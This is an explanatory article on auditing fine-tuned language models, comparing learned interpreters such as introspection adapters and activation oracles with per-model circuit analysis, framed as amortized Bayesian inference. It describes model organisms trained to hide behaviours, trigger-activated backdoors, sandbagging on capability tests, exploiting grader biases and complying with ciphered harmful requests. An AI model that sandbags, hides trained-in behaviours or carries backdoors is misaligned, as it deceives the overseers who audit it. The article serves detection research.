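# Amortized and per-model interpretability for frontier AI systems

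## What are learned interpreters and per-model analysis?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind today's AI systems. The field exists because developers design the training process but do not write by hand the mechanisms that give a network its abilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases do not.

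Researchers can study a particular network, the target model, in two ways. In per-model analysis, they fit or run their methods on the target from scratch, and do the same for each new target. They can instead train another model, called a learned interpreter, on many networks with known properties, until it can take a new network's weights or activations as input and return a description or a label. The networks it learns from are its training networks. This approach is a form of amortized inference, which means training a function once to map any observation to an answer, instead of solving each problem separately.

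A network's weights and architecture together determine everything it does, and neural networks are very good at learning functions. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) therefore asked why researchers don't train a network to map weights to interpretations. Atkinson saw two large obstacles. Correct labels are scarce, because producing them requires already knowing the properties that the interpreter is meant to find. Also, every earlier paper had used a medium-sized model to interpret a small or tiny one. Researchers have since applied interpreters to models with 70 billion weights, largely by having them describe only how a network differs from the model it came from.

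### Weights, activations and fine-tunes

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of numbers, applies some further operations, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in the matrices are the weights, also called parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position while it processes an input, so activations change with every prompt.

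A model's weights contain a hidden behaviour whether or not anything triggers it. Activations come from running the model on chosen text, so someone searching them may find no sign of the behaviour if that text doesn't trigger it. A developer of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, acknowledged in the online discussion of *Activation Oracles* that the technique will probably miss a rare behaviour that didn't affect the activations it received.

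Few people train a language model from scratch. Most take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller set of examples to produce a fine-tune. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the fine-tune's weights as θ = θ₀ + τ, where θ₀ is the base model's weights and τ is the change made by the extra training. Everything new about the fine-tune is contained in τ, but reading τ directly would not help, because it can consist of billions of small numbers. According to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning datasets are also often undisclosed or too large to work through.

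A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter keeps τ small. Training leaves the original weights fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, for a weight matrix W. The fine-tuned model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, B is 8,192 by 64 and A is 64 by 8,192, so together they hold about one million, a sixty-fourth as many. The adapter is a compact record of what fine-tuning changed. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trained model can predict attributes of an adapter from these matrices without running the base model.

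To test an auditing method, researchers need models whose secrets they already know, so they build such models and call them model organisms, a term from biology. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 of them, built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The team installed the behaviour with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, trained either on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of them showing the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. The models then often admitted the behaviour when asked. The team wanted models that conceal things, so it trained a second adapter against such admissions and merged it with the first.

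### A behaviour, a mechanism or a warning

"Understanding a model" can mean several things, and a buyer should know which is on offer. A description of behaviour states what the model does and when, for example that it adds spelling mistakes when a user asks it to correct spelling. An explanation of a mechanism states how the parts of the network produce that output. A warning, such as a score above some threshold, only signals that something deserves a closer look.

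A description of a model's behaviour can leave out how the model produces it. A small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that has learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, gives the same answers as any other correct adder. Sharkey and colleagues recount that one such network used a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as waves, and that researchers understood this only in retrospect. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint overview by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, report tracing a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features for Texas became active, then features that promote the word "Austin". The trace also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. The model's answer alone would not have revealed these steps.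 But such a trace covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without directly showing how the model adds in general.

Learned interpreters have so far mostly produced descriptions rather than mechanistic explanations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* calls its own technique "fundamentally non-mechanistic" and leaves questions about mechanism to other methods. The clearest examples are in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose interpreter is a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own trained-in behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tested it on nine models they had trained to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. For seven of them, the adapter's output revealed at least once that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but it did not mention the cipher. For another model,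 trained to exploit the biases of the automated grader used in its training, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 known behaviours but never the aim that connected them. Those 16 findings may be enough for a company deciding whether to release a model, but they don't identify the cause for a company that wants to remove it.

An adapter's answers can provide a useful warning even when they describe a model's behavior incorrectly. Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on two models from an earlier auditing game that had been trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability. The adapter's descriptions did not cleanly match what the models had learned to do, but 33.0% of its answers mentioned some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. This signal is too noisy for a single answer to show whether a model is sandbagging, but in the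 original game ten other detection methods had all failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably.

### The suspect fine-tune

Suppose a company orders a customer-service assistant from a contractor. The contractor delivers a fine-tune of a well-known open model, without the training data. The assistant works, but it also has a behaviour that nobody asked for.

Goel and colleagues built harmless models of this kind. One of them, a fine-tune of the open model Qwen3-8B, works references to American professional basketball into its answers if the user's message opens with a "SEP code" beginning 432. With a wrong code, or none, it responds like an ordinary assistant. If the model gave bad financial advice instead of mentioning basketball, the company would have a real problem, and would be unlikely to discover it by chatting with the model. When Goel and colleagues asked models like this 20 ordinary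 questions and had another language model guess the hidden topic from the replies, the guesses scored an average of 1.38 on a five-point scale.

The company assigns two teams to the case. The first takes the model apart, following the steps that Sharkey and colleagues set out for reverse engineering anything: break the object into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. Here the parts might be features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The goal is to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. If the work succeeds, the company learns what triggers the behaviour and which components produce it, and can check this explanation by disabling those components. The work may well fail, because the team has to choose which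 prompts to study and does not know the code. The team must also repeat most of the work for the next suspect model, though some tools carry over. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, ran ready-made SAEs from the company Goodfire on their targets.

The company's second team uses a learned interpreter. Shenoy and colleagues made 682 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories and paired each with statements of what it had learned to do. One fine-tune plays down fire risks, and another answers mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers then trained a single adapter on fine-tunes from this collection, so that attaching it to any of them makes the model output the matching statement. The second team needs an adapter trained this way for the suspect's base model. The team attaches the adapter to the suspect, asks it whether it has any unusual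 habits, and reads the replies, without having to guess the code. An earlier adapter of the same type, which Goel and colleagues trained on 4,660 fine-tunes, averaged 4.76 on the test where the 20 questions averaged 1.38.

That one-sided result came from models that closely resembled the training networks, since every one of them hid a favourite topic behind a trigger. AuditBench is a harder test. There, an automated investigator with ten guesses at each model identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time using Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. When applied to models with none of the behaviours it had trained on, the adapter still tended to produce descriptions from its training set. The second team therefore has a quick answer that may be wrong and doesn't explain how the behaviour works, while the first team may have no answer for weeks.

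### Why frontier systems make the choice pressing

Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, are very large. Most developers do not publish the size of their closed models, but some open models give an idea. The investor Tunguz put Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion. That makes Kimi K3 40 times the size of the Llama model in AuditBench and roughly a thousand times the size of the Gemma model in the Dallas example. Larger models are more expensive to dissect, and it is also more expensive to make several hundred fine-tunes of them for an interpreter to learn from.

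A release also involves more than one network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "snapshots" that the company takes at various points in training, along with other versions produced along the way, including a "helpful-only" one without safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, so they are a single target for an interpreter. The card's evaluations cover the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, so an auditor who wants to know when in training a bad habit appeared also has to examine earlier ones.

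New frontier models can arrive before a detailed analysis of the previous one is finished. Anthropic dated the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 June 9, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 July 24, and the one for Fable 5.1 September 1. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. The longest gap between these dates is about ten weeks. A three-month analysis of Fable 5 that began on June 9 would have finished after Fable 5.1 came out. OpenAI is also setting the pace. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic releasing new models within hours of each other on September 22.

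Below the frontier, there are far more models than any team of analysts could study. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public platform for open models, reports that the platform grew to more than 2 million public models in 2025. *Adapters as Data* (2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters in public repositories in the hundreds of thousands. According to a later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Even if a team could analyze one model in a week, at least 1,260 new Qwen derivatives would appear in that time.

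A shared interpreter is well suited to that many models. It suits frontier models less well, because an introspection adapter works on the descendants of one base model. A developer who moves to a new base needs new training networks and a new adapter.

The comparison between the two approaches depends on three issues. An interpreter shared among many targets may be less accurate than a method fitted to a single target. If the target is unlike any of the networks the interpreter was trained on, the interpreter can give a fluent but false answer. Most of the spending on a shared interpreter comes before the first target arrives, whereas per-model analysis requires new spending for every target.

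## In what sense is a learned interpreter doing amortized inference?

Physicists, neuroscientists and statisticians already train a single network and use it for many inference problems. They call this simulation-based inference, and its mathematics describes exactly what the network learns. Many learned interpreters are trained with the same kind of loss, so much of that description applies to them too.

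### Inferring a hidden setting from simulations

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a thrown ball. The simulator is a program that takes the angle of the throw and returns the distance the ball travels. The force is fixed, but the tailwind varies and the distance measurement contains some error, so the same angle gives a different distance each time. Suppose someone measures a throw of 13 metres and wants to know the angle, which is the simulator's hidden setting.

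Bayesian inference gives a probability for every possible angle. It starts from a prior, p(s), which is the probability of each setting s before the measurement. For the ball, this is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The likelihood, p(x | s), is the probability of observing x if the setting is s. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(s | x) = p(x | s) p(s) / p(x)

The left-hand side is the posterior. Dividing by p(x), the overall probability of observing x, makes its probabilities add up to one. For 13 metres the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there, while a throw at an intermediate angle would go too far.

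For many simulators, nobody can calculate the likelihood, because the program may make thousands of random choices. The program is still easy to run, so an older method, approximate Bayesian computation, tries many settings and keeps those whose output comes close to the observation. A strict definition of "close" rejects almost every run, while a loose one gives an inaccurate posterior. The researcher also has to choose a measure of distance, which is simple for a measurement in metres but much harder for an observation made of millions of numbers, such as a network's weights.

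Neural posterior estimation trains a network instead. The researcher draws a setting s from the prior, runs the simulator to produce an observation x, and repeats this many times. The resulting pairs train an inference network, q(s | x), which takes an observation and returns a distribution over settings. The loss for each pair is −log q(s | x), which is lower when the network gives the true setting a higher probability. Deistler and colleagues trained such a network on 1,000 simulated throws. It then returned posteriors for 13, 15 and 16 metres in a single pass each, with no further simulation.

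This reuse makes the inference amortized. Classical methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the possible settings by a long random walk, start over for every observation. *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) calls this the "per-instance paradigm". Per-model analysis is its counterpart in interpretability.

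### Neural networks as the observations

In interpretability, the observation is a neural network instead of a distance, and the setting is whatever the interpreter should report about the network.

| Simulation-based inference | Thrown ball | Learned interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Setting, s | Angle of the throw | Property to report, such as a hidden behaviour |
| Prior | Plausible angles | Mix of properties among the training networks |
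| Simulator | Flight with a random tailwind | Pipeline that trains a network to have the property |
| Data, x | Distance | The network's weights or activations |
| Inference network, q | Network that maps distance to angles | The interpreter |

We write s for the setting, although statisticians usually write θ. Interpretability papers already use θ for a network's weights, which are the data here.

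The introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues fit the scheme closely. To make most of their training networks, they chose a behaviour and described it in a system prompt to Llama 3.3 70B. They then fine-tuned Llama on the outputs that a judging model accepted as showing the behaviour. This pipeline is the simulator, and it is random because the outputs are sampled. The prior is the list of behaviours they chose. Their full collection has 28 sandbagging models out of 682, so training on all of it, with each model equally likely to be drawn, would set the prior probability of sandbagging at about 4%, perhaps unintentionally.

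The adapter's loss is −log of the probability that the adapted model gives to the correct description when asked about its behaviour. This has the same form as −log q(s | x) if the interpreter is written, as in *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026), as a function that takes a fine-tune's weights and returns a model that answers questions. The weights are then the input x, even though the model under study seems to be doing the answering. The match is more direct for activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) defines an oracle as a probability distribution over answers, given a question and a set of activations.

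### What the log loss teaches an interpreter

Let p(s, x) be the joint distribution of properties and networks that the training pipeline produces. The interpreter's expected loss is an average over that distribution:

L(q) = E[−log q(s | x)]

Adding and subtracting log p(s | x), the log of the true posterior, splits it in two:

L(q) = E[−log p(s | x)] + E[log p(s | x) − log q(s | x)]

The first term does not involve q, so training cannot change it. It is the uncertainty about the property that would remain for a perfect reader of x. To see what the second term is, hold x fixed and average over s. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior to the interpreter's answer:

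KL = Σ p(s | x) log [p(s | x) / q(s | x)]

The expected loss is therefore a constant plus the average KL divergence over the networks that the pipeline produces. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the best possible interpreter outputs the true posterior, p(s | x), for every network the pipeline can produce.

Other losses share this property with the log loss. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, states the objective for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any loss that only the correct probability minimises on average. It treats the choice between competing models as ordinary classification, in which one draws a label, simulates data under it, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the data. A yes-or-no question about a network, such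 as whether it has a backdoor, has the same structure. Losses without this property give other answers. Squared error on the angle, for example, yields the average of the posterior, which for the 13-metre throw would be an angle between the two peaks and almost certainly wrong.

Every p in the derivation refers to the training networks. If the interpreter is given a network that the pipeline would never produce, the loss does not constrain its answer. This is the problem of misspecification. The result also assumes that the interpreter is flexible enough to represent the posterior for every network, and any shortfall in flexibility contributes to the amortization gap.

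The derivation also concerns the expected loss, while real training minimises an average over a finite set of networks. Boëlle and colleagues found that a standard introspection adapter memorised its training models. The training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, and performance on AuditBench peaked early and then fell slightly. To counter this, they blended the weights of two fine-tunes and trained the adapter to report both behaviours. When 75% of the training models were blended, the verbalization rate (the share of answers that correctly state the behaviour) was 4.7 percentage points higher. Blending changes the simulator, in Bayesian terms, so the ideal answer becomes the posterior for a mixture of ordinary and blended fine-tunes.

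### A worked example with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Suppose someone trains an interpreter on 1,000 networks, half of them with a backdoor, and the interpreter can detect only one pattern in the weights. The pattern appears in 450 of the 500 backdoored networks and 100 of the 500 clean ones. The posterior probability of a backdoor is therefore 450/550, or 0.82, for a network with the pattern and 50/450, or 0.11, for a network without it.

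An interpreter that answers 0.70 when it detects the pattern is too cautious. Its extra loss on those networks is the KL divergence between the two answers:

0.82 × ln(0.82/0.70) + 0.18 × ln(0.18/0.30) ≈ 0.037

The ideal interpreter's loss is 0.474 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because 100 of the networks are clean and it cannot tell which. An interpreter that answers 0.70 has a loss of 0.511 nats. More training can remove the difference of 0.037 nats, but only better evidence can reduce the ideal interpreter's loss.

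Suppose the interpreter is then used on public models, of which only 1% have a backdoor. Out of 10,000 such models, 90 backdoored ones and 1,980 clean ones would show the pattern, so the correct probability is 90/2,070, or about 0.04. The interpreter still outputs 0.82, because it learned its task perfectly and 0.82 is correct for the training networks. A user who knows both base rates can correct the output by hand. Alternatively, the developer can train the interpreter across many base rates and give it the relevant one as an input, which Kühmichel and colleagues describe as extending the "amortization scope".

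A real system has almost the same numbers. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny transformers, each with about 2,000 parameters. They tested it on 100 networks, half of them backdoored. At one threshold, it flagged 94% of the networks with the simplest type of backdoor and 20% of the clean ones. If half the networks in a population have this type of backdoor and the rest are clean, a flagged network has a backdoor with probability 0.94/(0.94 + 0.20), or 0.82. If only 1% have one, the probability is under 0.05.

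The oracle does not calculate this probability itself, though. The roughly 4,400 networks it trained on had ten kinds of deliberate but harmless defect, and none had a backdoor, so a strict posterior under those networks would put the probability of a backdoor at zero. Kabra and colleagues instead ask the oracle 13 questions about anomalies in the weights, turn the answers into scores, and use the average score to flag possible backdoors. The oracle's success at this shows that an interpreter can be useful outside its training distribution, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that.

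The mix of training networks also seems to matter for introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on different sets of seven of their eight categories and tested them on AuditBench models with misaligned traits. Including the harmless role-play category cut the average rate at which the adapters reported those traits from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples conditioned the adapter against predicting harmful behaviour. A lower prior on harmful behaviour would have the same effect. Some of the differences in this experiment came from noise between training runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

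### Inputs, fine-tunes and architectures

An interpreter can be shared across many inputs to one model, across many fine-tunes of one base model, or across models with different architectures. In papers, "amortized" mostly refers to sharing across inputs, which does not reduce the work of interpreting the next model.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one example of a learned interpreter that does amortized inference. One could search separately for the best combination of dictionary features for each activation, minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features. An SAE's encoder replaces this search with a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) explicitly describes this as amortized inference. The encoder approximates the single most probable combination, whereas neural posterior estimation returns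 a whole distribution. The encoder needs no labels because it is trained to reconstruct the activation. An SAE is amortized over activations but is still a per-model method.

The same is true of learned explainers for feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. One popular score is the Shapley value, the average change in the output from adding a feature to a group of others, taken over all possible orders of adding features. The number of possible groups doubles with every added feature, so in practice people estimate the values from samples. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation with a chapter called "Amortized Interpretability", Yang (2026) trained a model to predict the values directly for a text classifier. The model learned efficiently from 10% of the training data. Its scores were more faithful to the classifier than those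 from a sampling method that used little compute, but less faithful than those from sampling methods that used more.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) takes the same approach to images. Training its explainer for one vision model takes about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, and the explainer makes up that time after roughly 1,000 to 19,000 explanations, depending on the method it replaces. Wiest, Ariq and Chowdhury (2026), in *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability*, use no trained explainer. They measure which parts of a frozen model are sensitive for a fixed set of inputs, store the results, and estimate the sensitivities for a new input from similar stored ones. They also prove a version of the split derived above, with squared error in place of log loss. One part of the error comes from what the summary of the input leaves out, and storing more examples cannot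 reduce it.

Work on controlling models now also uses the term "amortized". *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) trains a small subnetwork to replace a repeated search for steering directions, which are vectors that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

An auditor with many suspect models to check needs an interpreter that works across fine-tunes, but research on such interpreters uses different vocabulary. Goel and colleagues use "amortized" in a table, for the number of seconds it took to train each fine-tune. Shenoy and colleagues point out that their adapter takes a lot of compute upfront but little to apply, and Boëlle and colleagues call the approach "train-once, audit-many". Both describe amortization without using the word, but they present the work as introspection, a model's ability to report on itself. The idea that such an adapter approximates a Bayesian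 posterior is an inference from the form of its loss.

Activation oracles fall between sharing across inputs and sharing across models. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, and it learns from that model's activations on many texts, so one oracle is shared across inputs. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also tested their oracles across models, using activations from fine-tuned versions of the original model, for example to recover a secret word that a model had learned to hide.

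Sharing across architectures has progressed least. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one language model to explain activations from Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen models, but each new model still needs its own adapter to translate its activations into a form the shared model can read. Once the adapter is in place, the skill of answering questions does transfer. When the team tuned the shared model on Llama activations, froze it, and trained only a new adapter for a Qwen model, its answers scored 0.347 for similarity in meaning to the correct ones, compared with 0.344 after full training for the Qwen model. The target networks in *Weight Oracles* share no base model either, but they are all tiny transformers of nearly the same design.

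*Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2019) predates these interpreters and provides a formal precedent for inference over a family of models. A standard inference network computes f(x), a posterior for observation x under one fixed probabilistic model. The paper's system, MetaVAE, computes g(D, x), where D is a sample of data that indicates which model applies. The paper calls this "doubly-amortized" inference because it shares computation across observations and across models. The analogy is to doctors who move to a new population and draw on similar patients they have seen before, rather than learning medicine again. On handwritten digits rotated or distorted in ways absent from training, MetaVAE's features gave 10–50% better classification than those of the comparison methods.

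Wu and colleagues' scheme assumes that all the models have the same kinds of variables, that the question is the same for each, and that the models are similar in structure. Interpreters need these assumptions too. Wu and colleagues say they do not intend the method to be universal. Fine-tunes of one base meet these conditions well, because their weights have identical shapes and the auditor asks the same question of each. Models with different architectures fail the first condition. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and one in Qwen3-4B has 2,560, so Universal Activation Verbalizer needs a separate adapter for each.

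MetaVAE also shows that a shared interpreter needs information about which model it is interpreting. An introspection adapter gets this information by being attached to the fine-tuned model. The improved adapter in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* also processes the base model's output and the change due to fine-tuning separately. An activation oracle can get this information only from the activations.

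### Where the analogy is weaker

In the ball example, the label is correct by definition because the simulator used that angle. The label on a fine-tune usually records what someone tried to train into it, which may be more or less than what the model learned. Shenoy and colleagues found that some of their models with rare quirks never showed the quirk when tested, despite being labeled as having it. Leaving these models out of the training set made no significant difference to a Qwen3-14B adapter.

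Incomplete labels are the more serious problem. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares two fine-tuning recipes, one applying a rank-64 adapter to layers 0 to 30 and the other a rank-16 adapter to all layers. Only the first produced models whose behaviour spread beyond anything in the training data. Labels copied from the training data would be the same for both recipes, so they would give an interpreter no training signal to report the difference. *LoRAcles* has a similar problem. It trains interpreters on LoRA adapters that were themselves trained on small sets of documents, and its labels are answers to questions about those documents rather than descriptions of how the model's behaviour changed. The method still achieved the best results to date on AuditBench, so interpreters can learn a useful skill from imperfect labels.

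Researchers can also measure the network after training and use the measurement as the label, though this limits the labels to properties someone thought to measure. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts* collected 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face, most of them not built for auditing, and ran them on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for compliance with harmful requests, and the label was the difference from the base model's average. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an interpreter to predict a model's behavior from its activations. In both cases the property results from the network, whereas the angle caused the distance. The derivation still holds because it needs only pairs of properties and networks, whichever came first.

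The source of the uncertainty also differs. Nobody could work out the ball's angle for certain from a distance of 13 metres, because the wind is unknown, whereas a complete set of weights fully determines how the network behaves. If the question is whether the network has a backdoor, the exact posterior given all the weights is 0 or 1, and the 0.82 in the worked example is correct only for an interpreter that sees a single pattern. An interpreter with access to every weight is limited mostly by its training and computing power. The limit can be severe, as with the cryptographic backdoors cited by Kabra and colleagues, which no efficient method can trigger without the key. Questions about a model's history are more like the ball example, since different datasets can produce nearly the same weights.

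An interpreter that answers "yes" or "no" gives a probability that anyone can read off, but one that writes free text spreads its probability over every wording of the same claim, so the probability of one sentence is a poor guide to how likely the claim is. The standard loss can also distort the answers. Boëlle and colleagues divide each answer's loss by its length, and the ideal interpreter under that loss gives each answer a probability proportional to its posterior probability divided by its length. If two equally likely descriptions have 10 and 20 tokens, the shorter one gets two thirds of their combined probability.

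Shenoy and colleagues move further from the log loss in a second stage of training, direct preference optimization. They sample answers from the adapter, have another model score them for accuracy, and train the adapter to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This raised the verbalization rate, but the result that the best interpreter answers with the posterior no longer applies. How often the adapter gives an answer is also a poor guide to the probability that it is true. All nine cipher models had the behaviour, but only 7% to 28% of the adapter's answers about each model were correct.

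Finally, a posterior treats the possible answers as mutually exclusive. This suits the 13-metre throw, because only one angle produced it. But several descriptions of a network can be true at once. Some of the models that Shenoy and colleagues built have one harmful behaviour and two harmless distractors, yet the adapter learned to report a single behaviour per model. Explanations of mechanism raise the same problem, since several circuits may account for one behaviour equally well. If the training labels always give just one of them, the interpreter learns to predict which explanation the labeller would have chosen.

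## How does per-model analysis work, and how far does it scale?

Per-model analysis can explain how a model produces a behaviour, because researchers change the target's own components and measure the effect.

### Finding a circuit by patching

A model should complete the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". To find the circuit behind this answer, a researcher writes a second prompt that differs only in the part of interest, such as the same sentence about Roger Federer. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The researcher also needs a measure of the behaviour. A common choice is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Here it would be the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "tennis".

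The next step is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the Federer prompt with one component's output replaced by its stored value from the Jordan prompt. Suppose the score is 4 on the Jordan prompt and −3 on the Federer prompt, and patching one attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, raises the −3 to 0.5. This recovers 3.5 of the 7 points between the prompts, so the head carries much of the information about the athlete. If patching a head leaves the score at −3, the head either carries none of that information or works only in combination with another.

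Researchers can also patch a single connection by changing only what one component receives from another. They score every connection this way and prune those with scores near zero, which leaves a candidate circuit. A faithfulness test then checks whether the circuit is enough by itself. The researcher runs the Jordan prompt and overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from the Federer prompt. If the score falls only from 4 to 3.3, the circuit preserves 6.3 of the 7 points, or 90%. This percentage depends on what the researcher uses to overwrite the rest. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, cite evidence that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes of this kind.

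Researchers first did all this by hand. Conmy and colleagues then automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which works backwards from the output, tries removing each connection in turn, and discards it if the output barely changes. Every trial needs another run of the model, so a graph with 100,000 connections needs about 100,000 runs. Attribution patching replaces the trials with an estimate. If a is an activation on one prompt, a′ is its value on the other, and m is the score, then

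change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives ∂m/∂a for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass score the whole network. The formula treats the model's response as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong where the response levels off. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes gradient estimates as faster but lower in quality. A researcher can use them to shortlist connections and then test those connections with actual patching.

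Patching shows which components matter for a behaviour, but not what they represent. An attention head that matters for basketball may have many unrelated functions in other text.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues looked for smaller, more readable units, concentrating on the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block in each layer that processes every token position separately. An MLP's units, called neurons, often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

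An SAE can separate such a mixture into features, but it only describes an activation at one point in the network. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the activation entering the MLP in layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

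a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The researchers then build an attribution graph of the model's computation on one prompt. They fix the attention patterns at the values the model produced and add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. This makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions. For example, if a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "basketball" feature, it contributes 2. One backward pass from each feature finds all the contributions it receives.

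Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. On one prompt, the default settings left 55 nodes, while settings that preserved more of the computation left 236. The researchers then group features that play the same role. For example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but they played the same role in one prompt because the model was writing an acronym and only the initial D mattered.

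For the Jordan prompt, the graph of an 18-layer research model had two main paths. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other led from the name to features for basketball. The researchers tested this by suppressing the sport features and the Jordan features separately in the model. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer but much less effect on the other group, as expected from parallel paths.

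A more precise test used the addition problem 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku solved using one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, which is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the separate paths than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

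### How much the graphs explain

Replacing every MLP with a transcoder produces only a rough copy of the model. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku had an error of 21.7% with 30 million features, so tripling the number of features did not make up for Haiku being harder to reconstruct.

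Error nodes make an individual graph match the model's output exactly, but nobody can interpret them. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features rather than starting at an error node. In one example it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues compared designs on 260 prompts for the small model GPT-2, and the cross-layer version again did better, though not dramatically. They also found that one reasonable measure of quality can improve while another gets worse. Further training brought the outputs of one set of transcoders closer to GPT-2's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

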